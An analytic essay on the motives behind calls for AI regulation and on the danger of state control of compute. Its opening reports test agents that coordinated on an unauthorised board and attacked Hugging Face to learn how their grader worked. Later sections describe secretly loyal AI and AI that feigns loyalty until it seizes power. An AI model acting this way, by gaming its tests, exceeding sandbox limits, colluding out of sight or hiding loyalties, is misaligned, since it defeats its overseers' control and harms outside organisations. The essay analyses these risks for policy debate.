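In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, which are AI models that can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. METR later investigated and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR concluded that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

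Amodei stresses that the targets had nothing to do with the assigned task and that some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period runs from March to September 2027, so his forecast is still untested.

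The incident may only show that OpenAI was careless. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions both this reading of the year's AI hacks and the more alarming one, and thinks there is reason for concern either way. Amodei answers that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which had disclosed in July that its models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A misconfigured test is a human mistake, so this example partly supports the charge of carelessness. But if several of the best-funded laboratories make the same kind of mistake within months, it is reasonable to ask for outside checks on their work.

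The incident also bears on motive, because the alarm started with Hugging Face rather than with a company that wanted regulation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. The intrusion gave people across the industry a new reason to be afraid, which would explain why so many spoke up within a few weeks. But Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing in the same weeks, so the timing of Amodei's essay also fits a commercial motive.

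### What the companies ask for

Until this year Anthropic had mostly asked for disclosure. In his June essay, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June he thought the risks were clear enough for aviation-style testing, with the power to block or reverse a model's release.

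The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents to an agency within 15 days. The rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants to review these criteria at least annually and eventually replace the compute threshold with a test of what a model can do, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

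Amodei asked for weak rules when the evidence was weak and for stronger ones as the evidence grew, as a sincere person would. But strict testing might also have hurt Anthropic in 2023, when it was small, and by 2026 the company had grown enough to afford the tests easily.

On 9 September, Lehane asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessment, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He wanted the rules to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, and admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before the recent jump in capabilities.

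One of OpenAI's requests would have applied to its own conduct in July. It would require a company to notify another organisation promptly in writing if the company's model gets past that organisation's security controls during a test and reaches protected systems. OpenAI had already asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's reason. A company whose agents have just attacked another company also needs to repair its reputation, and it can want to do so without wanting to hurt a competitor.

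Amodei's essay, with its three-step plan, followed on 12 September. He says that "pacing" means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, rather than halting training.

Amodei also explains why he is asking now. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He thinks that pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive and cheat, so researchers can study the problem directly. He thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

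Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter, although Anthropic was behind OpenAI and a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have let it catch up. This is weak evidence that he doesn't support whatever slows the leader. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic was then trying to raise billions of dollars to train a much stronger model, and investors would not have liked a pause.

The November essay turns the plan into five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News sets out in detail:

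1. Developers would assess risks before releasing a frontier model, and also when they begin training it or using it internally. They would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body, or a third party that it licenses, would test and audit models. The authorities could stop a company from releasing a model that posed unacceptable risks, and from training it or using it internally.
3. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
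4. After a large gain in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could block their training or use.

The waiting period is the most novel of these. Suppose a developer needs T days to produce a new model with the help of the last one. Without a wait it can produce 365/T generations a year, and this number grows without limit as AI makes the work faster. With a wait of w days, the number is

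365 / (T + w).

Even if T fell to zero, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. If T were 30 days, the 60-day wait would cut the number from twelve a year to four. Human researchers could use the wait to examine each new model before it influenced its successor.

The rule limits the number of generations, but not how much more capable each one is. It also applies only after a large gain in capability, so a developer might avoid it by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, unless the law defined the term carefully.

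thezvi, who supports the principles, doubts that the first two have any teeth. He thinks companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law and reveal little. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework that it wrote for SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone, China included. The answer would be informative. If Amodei rejects a pause only because others would not stop, he should want one that stopped them all. But he has given two further reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, and thezvi finds no explanation in the essay for the second.

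### Warnings from before the boom

Scientists worried about machines escaping human control long before anyone could make money from warning about it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than humans at every such task could design still better machines. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

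Amodei's worries are also older than his company. In 2016, when he worked at Google, he and five co-authors wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it might learn to disable its own vision. They called this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents did something fairly similar when they tried to hack the program that graded them.

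"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows that Amodei took misbehaving AI seriously five years before he co-founded Anthropic. It does not show that he expected a catastrophe, because it discusses accidents and deliberately avoids relying on extreme scenarios. Some of its authors were also insiders, with three working at Google and one at OpenAI, which was then six months old.

People's early beliefs don't reliably show what motivates them now. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The company he runs now wants mandatory rules again. He may have believed in the danger throughout, but if so,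 something else also affects what he asks for.

Elon Musk's example makes it harder to treat early warnings as evidence of sincerity. He had warned about AI for years before he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4, but he had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared. A pause would have given his new company time to catch up.

Yoshua Bengio signed the same letter, and he was not building a rival company. He and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the research on which today's models depend. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. Both men are in effect warning against their own life's work, and neither needed the attention. Their eminence makes it hard to explain their warnings as a way to hold back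 competitors. It does not settle whether the danger is real, since Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

The fear is also common among less famous researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few company heads invented the fear.

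Bengio was already warning about AI in 2023, two years before he founded LawZero, a nonprofit to develop safer AI, so LawZero's funding cannot have caused his alarm. A critic could still point out that its first donors included Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, both also linked to METR and Anthropic.

### The July letter

In July, people at frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", from which Amodei took the title of his essay. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* names as signatories Anthropic co-founders Amodei and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need the option to gain time to deal with emerging risks. They also warned that companies were under heavy competitive pressure, which makes it hard for any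 of them to slow down alone.

The most prominent signatories have a financial stake in their companies' success, since senior people are paid partly in stock and founders own a great deal of it. The letter is better evidence that the fear is not just Anthropic's official position. Zhao signed it, though his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has since argued against a broad slowdown. But the letter asked very little of anyone, and a person can want the option of buying time without ever wanting to use it.

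### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

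Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of faking its concern. According to the near-complete text in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the risks. He wrote that people at Anthropic had absorbed them, but believed nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that should not begin on a private company's Slack. He hoped for agreements between American laboratories, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

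Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". The percentage is a personal estimate that nobody can check. His statement about the missing plan is better evidence of sincerity, because it did not obviously help a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

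Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic when he did. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, and that employees must stay six months before their stock vests. He still owns stock in OpenAI. Strict rules would lower the value of those shares if they held OpenAI back and raise it if they protected OpenAI from competitors, and which of these would happen is part of the dispute.

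Critics accept that Coxon left but think someone staged his departure. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, develops an argument Sacks made on his podcast. It notes that The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's post, which three professional AI safety advocates shared within 15 minutes. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, leads the AI Futures Project, for which Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than $2 million in 2025, by the newsletter's count. Tallinn therefore has money both in Anthropic and in a group that spread the warning about it. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, adds that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation.

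The most awkward claim for Coxon is that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, helped to arrange his media appearances. Pirate Wires reported this, citing an email that tried to book him for an interview the day after he resigned. Coxon had earlier answered "Not at all" when a Fox News host asked whether he worked with third parties on his campaign. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the report does not dispute what Coxon says about AI. The firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of talk about AI extinction, so hiring it does not make someone part of a conspiracy of doomsayers.

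Coxon gives a different account in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. The profile also complicates the theory in AI researcher Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a long-time believer in AI doom who entered the industry and then chose his moment to go public. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, but a former colleague remembers him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. A friend once tried and failed to talk him out of pretraining work because it was dangerous, an argument that a long-time believer would have been more likely to accept.

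If the email is genuine, "Not at all" was probably untrue, and people should trust Coxon somewhat less when he describes his own campaign. But the email is little evidence about whether he is afraid. Someone who thinks everyone may die has good reason to hire a publicist, and even Goertzel finds Coxon's fear heartfelt. The campaign would also have been an odd way to help Anthropic, since it reached 100 million people, two months before the share sale, with the message that the company was gambling with their lives.

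Coxon's sincerity does not show that his former employer is sincere, however. In Yandle's story, the Baptists are sincere and the bootleggers still profit. A company could hire frightened researchers, let them speak freely and use the alarm they cause to get a law that it wants for other reasons. Coxon's testimony makes this less likely in Anthropic's case, because he judged the company's efforts to be sincere even though he was leaving and had no reason to flatter it. But he had worked there for only four months, in a research job, and might not know why its executives chose one policy over another.

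### The claim that the warnings are marketing

Other critics think the warnings are a way to sell AI. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also tells people that it is powerful, and they may believe an apparent confession more readily than an advertisement. The historian Lee Vinsel (2021) coined "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a technology's inflated promises as fact and so helps spread them. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, as partly "a positioning statement", and Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of his September essay.

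These critics have a good precedent. In February 2019, when Amodei was helping lead its research, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version because people might misuse it. The announcement drew far more attention than a routine release would have. OpenAI published the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 is weak by today's standards.

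The sales pitch and the warning also share the premise that AI will be very powerful. Karpf notes that Anthropic, as it prepared its listing, was boasting of a $30 trillion addressable market, meaning everything customers might spend on such products. A market that large is plausible only if AI can do a great deal of the world's work, and AI that capable would be dangerous in the wrong hands. An investor who believes the warning is therefore more likely to believe the forecast, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to repeat the warning. That motive doesn't make the warning false or insincere, because a company that really thought its technology was that powerful would tell investors and the public the same thing.

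Some of Anthropic's critics say the warnings are terrible marketing. According to Kahn, Gavin Baker accused Amodei in August of turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to new data centres and making business harder for the whole industry. Amodei replied that the public distrusts AI companies mainly because they have not yet delivered benefits such as curing cancer, and that "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not win it back. Baker's complaint and the theory that the warnings are marketing could both be right if the warnings frighten voters and impress corporate buyers. By August, Anthropic's annual revenue rate was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, though Kahn attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding tools, which customers can judge for themselves.

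Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to seem reasonable, but admit to colleagues that they are much more afraid. If their warnings were mostly marketing, they should be calmer in private than in public. Hubinger, replying from inside Anthropic, supports Coxon's account as it applies to the company's researchers.

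## The case that the danger is state control of compute

Coxon and Hubinger fear AI that nobody controls, but other people are more afraid of AI that a government controls completely, because AI that carries out every order is what a tyrant would want. Their fear depends on the claims that a government can get enough chips and that a government with enough chips no longer needs many people.

### How chips become power

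Governments can control chips more easily than ideas or files, partly because officials can count them. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large data centres are hard to hide and that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the leading ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A government with enough influence over any of these companies can affect who gets chips. Sastry and colleagues want governments to use this influence for safety, but they warn that badly designed controls could centralise power and invade privacy.

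Chips turn into power through labour. Suppose a government commands an amount of compute C, and an AI system that can do one person's job needs an amount c while it runs. The government can then run

C / c

such workers at once. If engineers find a way to halve c, everyone who learns the method doubles their workforce, and a government with 60 per cent of the world's chips still has 60 per cent of the AI workers. Chips could therefore stay politically decisive even if, as Anthropic expects, dangerous models need less compute over time. Cheaper training would let more people build such a model, but few of them could run 100 million copies.

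Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could help a small group seize a country. It estimates that if AI systems are as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a single AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a person, so the project would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. The world's present labour force is under 4 billion. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of thousands.

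Amodei imagines a smaller workforce of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and analysing intelligence, and still have 70 million left.

Rulers today need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Civil servants can also leak an illegal plan, and workers can strike. A ruler with AI soldiers and officials would have much less to fear from such resistance. He might not need taxpayers much either, if he could tax a few AI companies instead. Governments that live on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, and Davidson and his colleagues expect AI revenue to have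 a similar effect.

### How an AI-enabled coup might happen

The three researchers describe three developments that would make a coup easier, even in a stable democracy. In one, which they call singular loyalty, AI workers in an army or government obey one person. This could arise without a plot. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Even a careful engineer would find the right rule hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what the law is.

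AI systems could also have secret loyalties, working for one person while appearing to serve an institution. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could do the same to the next, and an army might eventually buy one of these systems. In April 2025, Davidson and his colleagues thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because it took a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. Automated research would remove the need for those people. Methods of detection will improve as well, and the researchers don't claim to know whether they will improve enough to catch secret loyalties.

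The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy than anyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier developers, and a government could merge those that remain into a single project for security. The leading developer could keep its lead by buying more chips or, the researchers add, by lobbying for restrictions on its competitors. If Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, then the company is also making a coup more likely.

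A usurper wouldn't need the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. He could command loyal robots, activate secretly loyal ones, hack someone else's or build his own in an automated factory. A president could also seize power without robots. AI advisers could find him legal loopholes and help him win elections, and cheap AI labour could let him monitor his opponents and enforce the law selectively against them.

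In several of these scenarios, the culprit is a company executive. Forethought considers executives the people most likely to insert secret loyalties, so the study supports a fear of anyone who controls a great deal of compute, including Amodei. Its suspicion of the heads of leading AI companies also makes a bias toward Anthropic less likely. Readers might suspect such a bias because Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose co-founder is married to Anthropic's president.

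The remedies all aim to make a usurper depend on other people again:

- Governments would forbid any one person to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and would buy military systems from several independent developers. Developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty.
- Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, with access to the training data and code. Developers would keep a digital fingerprint of each model's weights in several places, so that tampering would show. Security measures would apply to the chief executive too.
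- Developers would tell auditors, and legislators from all major parties, what their systems can do and how they use their compute. They would share AI that is good at strategy widely, while several government bodies supervised AI that can design weapons.

The researchers also want governments to avoid a single national AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. They concede that a single project could reduce some of those risks, because it would have no domestic rival to race against and might better protect its models from theft.

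A leader strong enough to stage a coup could abolish many of these protections first. Davidson and his colleagues accept this, but answer that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and that many usurpers would not act without an easy opportunity. That seems right, but it is less reassuring if the leader is patient and has a loyal legislature.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that organisations take decades to adopt a powerful technology, especially for work in which mistakes are dangerous. This is a reason to doubt the whole timetable. If they are right, rulers will need human soldiers and civil servants for a long time. The objection is strong against robot armies but weaker against exclusive access, since a president could consult a secret AI strategist without replacing anyone.

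Later events have made the hacking scenario easier to picture. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, to help them find and fix weaknesses in their systems. This made those systems harder to attack, but it also meant that a private company chose who received the protection.

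The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to interpret. Hundreds of agents worked together to break into a company, which a usurper would find useful, but nobody had told them to do it. A would-be dictator cannot rely on AI that its own makers cannot control, though he might not realise this in time. Davidson and his colleagues point out that a coup could succeed with AI that pretended to be loyal until it took power for itself.

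### When the feared state is foreign

For many American advocates of restriction, the state they fear is China. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei listed the actors who might use AI to seize power and put the Chinese Communist Party first. In his June essay, he argues that democracies should deny China chips and the machines that make them, because AI will soon determine which countries are powerful and China would use it for repression. He wants democracies to share this equipment freely with one another, and supports two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls.

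This fear explains why someone would ask for export controls, but not why the same person would ask for safety tests on American models. Someone who feared only China would want American developers to go as fast as possible, which is why Sacks uses China as an argument against regulation. Amodei must have another motive for wanting the tests, and the one he gives is the danger of AI itself.

Restricting China's access to advanced chips can also increase the danger at home. Every chip that China cannot buy is likely to end up in the United States or an allied country. Forethought warns that if one country gained a very large lead in AI, people who seized power there might be able to dominate the rest of the world. Rivalry with China is also the usual argument for a centralized AI project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended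 an AI effort modeled on the Manhattan Project.

Amodei tries to deal with both dangers. He wants the democratic coalition to have enough drones, automated factories and classified compute to defend itself, which means giving its governments more computing power. He relies on law to stop them from misusing it.

### When the feared state is one's own

Under the laws he proposes, courts and legislatures would oversee autonomous weapons alongside commanders, and a judge or legal panel might hold an off switch. The government could not use these weapons against Americans. Agencies could no longer avoid privacy law by buying personal data in bulk from companies. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own. These laws would restrict what the state may do with AI without limiting how many chips it may have.

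Other people who fear the American government conclude that it should have as little to do with AI as possible. Adam Thierer takes this position in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that competing companies find out by trying them. In his view, officials who part-owned the industry would end up choosing which companies deserved support and which uses were worthwhile. He would still accept broad taxes and regulations that apply to all industries.

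The wartime takeover of the American telephone network is a precedent. The Post Office took control in August 1918, raised rates and returned the network a year later. Thierer argued in a 1994 article, *Unnatural Monopoly*, that the episode helped AT&T, the dominant company, secure its monopoly, and that government control and regulatory capture therefore went together.

Andreessen worries more about control of speech than about military force. He expects people to reach schools, hospitals and government offices through AI, which he calls "the control layer for everything in the future", according to UnHerd. A government that controlled the models could shape what people learn and which services they receive. He thinks this would be far more dangerous than censorship of social media.

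He also told the podcaster Joe Rogan in November 2024 that, at meetings that spring, members of the Biden administration had described a plan for "full government control" of a small number of large AI companies. Legal Insurrection (2024) reports him saying that they told him not to bother with start-ups because they would not allow start-ups to succeed. In another telling, reproduced by Mind Matters, the speakers were "very senior people in the White House", and they also meant to stop people from publishing AI code on the internet.

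If Andreessen's account is accurate, it is excellent evidence that at least some officials wanted regulation to lead to state control. But outsiders cannot easily check it, because, as TechCrunch (2024) pointed out, nobody knew whom he had met or how the others would remember the conversation. His business partner Ben Horowitz had described the White House's attitude more mildly that July. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, he complained that officials thought they knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". Many people in the industry shared this prediction about cost, but an investor in start-ups might still hear it as a threat from officials who had the power to make it true.

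TechCrunch reported that Altman, who also met with the administration, said he never heard anything like the plan Andreessen described. His statement is weak evidence, since OpenAI would surely have been one of the two or three favoured companies.

The administration's public record is better evidence of the officials' position than anyone's memory of the meetings. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but not to get a licence, and it told agencies to promote competition in AI. In July 2024, a few months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency recommended against restricting open-weight models for the time being. In January 2025 the administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open ones. This record is strong evidence against a settled plan to abolish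 start-ups and open models, though some officials may still have wanted one and said so.

Sacks revived the story in March 2026 and used it against Anthropic, saying that the officials responsible now worked there, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it wanted to limit how the military used its models. A company that wanted the state to control AI would have had little reason to seek those limits.

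### The case for public ownership

Senator Sanders thinks Andreessen and Thierer are worried about the wrong people. He argues that a few very rich men already control AI and that nobody elected them. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill he introduced in June 2026 would give a public fund half the stock of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. The government would also have as many seats on each company's board as the other shareholders. Sanders wants it to use this power "to block decisions that hurt our citizens", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026).

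He argues partly from fairness. Developers trained their models on what millions of people had written, so he thinks those people should share the profits. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict that their products will ruin people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says oligarchs cannot be trusted with it. Hardly anyone would let a private company own nuclear weapons, even if it passed an annual audit. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He calls this permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a company would still be liable for smaller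 harms under ordinary law. But he is right that the public cannot see inside the laboratories and has to guess whether their warnings are true.

Private control can also weaken the defence against foreign states. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports lawmakers' concern that more powerful chips might reach Beijing. Higdon objects that private companies make decisions that affect national security without answering to voters.

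Some advocates want public control of computing itself. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that Henry Ford tried in 1921 to acquire government factories and lease a federal dam on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that has supplied electricity to the region ever since. Kim reports that advocates now want government to play a larger part in managing computing capacity, electricity and data. Others, he writes, would settle for a "golden share", which would let the government veto company decisions that threaten public safety.

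These arguments make a good case against leaving AI to a few executives, but they are less convincing about why the state would be a safer owner. Under the Sanders plan, the government would have half the votes, enough to block any proposal and one short of passing its own. With a single friendly director, the president could control a company's chips. The fund would have been under Donald Trump in its first years, though Sanders may picture a president who shares his values. Thierer notes that senior members of Trump's administration have discussed taking shares in AI companies.

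Ownership would also give the government a reason to protect the industry. Sanders's office puts the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* puts the annual payment at $1,000 per person. Payments to about 340 million Americans would total $340 billion a year, so the fund would need to earn nearly 5 per cent annually to keep its value. A safety agency that delayed an important model could reduce every voter's payment. The socialist site WSWS (2026) opposes the plan on similar grounds, arguing that a state with half the shares would have an overriding interest in propping up their price.

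Sanders's fear is therefore nearly the opposite of the fear of state control of compute. He wants strict limits on AI companies because he trusts elected government more than he trusts their owners.

### From a veto to control

Sacks and Thierer suspect that regulators would end up with much the same power as owners, but Anthropic's June proposal would give them less. The government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline's planes but can't send them anywhere. The company would keep its chips and weights and could go on training.

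Amodei's November principles go further, because they would also let the authorities stop a company from training a model or using it internally, which could in effect mean ordering a data centre to stand idle. To enforce such an order, inspectors would have to know where the large clusters of chips are and what each is being used for. The regulator still could not use the chips itself, but a later government that wanted to seize them would inherit records of where to find them.

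The clearest test so far came in June 2026 and involved no safety regulator. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had acted after Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told it about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, according to Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*. Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards.

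Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explains that the act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The government therefore already had a veto over frontier models, with far fewer conditions than Amodei was proposing, and defeating a safety law would not remove it. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

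Thierer, by contrast, objected that "politically unfavored actors" could suddenly have to withdraw their models to satisfy people in the administration. In the same remarks, reproduced by the R Street Institute, he said the government's supposedly voluntary vetting of models was "not voluntary at all". His worry about new powers is reasonable, since officials who stretch one law can stretch another. He was also consistent, whereas Techdirt accuses several investors who had feared that Biden would shut down powerful models of cheering when Trump did it.

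The episode shows how a veto can give a government exclusive access to a model without its needing to own any chips. On 26 June, four days before it lifted the order, the government told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. Officials then had permission to use a powerful model while the public did not. The period was short and the reason may have been innocent, but this is the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues warn about.

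Exempting the state from restrictions would bring a regulator closer to controlling compute, as would letting it attach conditions unrelated to safety. An agency that can refuse to approve a model can offer approval in exchange for changes to the model's political answers or computing time for the army. The power to decide who may buy chips, or whose work a data centre must do first, would go further. American presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make manufacturers fill government orders first. Governments would gain full control if they took custody of the weights or merged the companies into one project.

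A well-written law could permit the veto and forbid most of the rest. It could limit the grounds for refusal, require published reasons and a quick decision, and let companies appeal to a court. It could also apply the same tests to models that the government uses. Amodei's June proposal limits the grounds for refusal and calls for protection against favouritism, but critics are entitled to see the details before they trust it. Forethought partly agrees with him, suggesting that regulators could require approval for certain dangerous developments so that no company decides alone.

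The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran have proposed, would need similar protections. It would require companies to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models in an emergency. A president who could declare the emergency himself could use the law to switch off AI that his opponents or the courts had come to rely on.

The arrangement the White House chose has few of these protections. In August it completed a voluntary procedure under which companies submit models to the government before release (Schwartz and Palazzolo, *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*). It did not plan to publish the procedure, according to Axios reporting quoted by Techdirt. If the rules stay secret, a company that the government treats unfairly will find it hard to prove that anyone broke them.

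## How motive can be inferred from evidence

Even when a rule and its history are public, it is hard to prove that a company skewed the rule in its own favor. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets out what such a proof would need.

### The standard of proof for capture

They count something as capture only if the industry diverted regulation consistently or repeatedly, by its own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

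1. State what the public interest required, in terms definite enough that the statement could turn out to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

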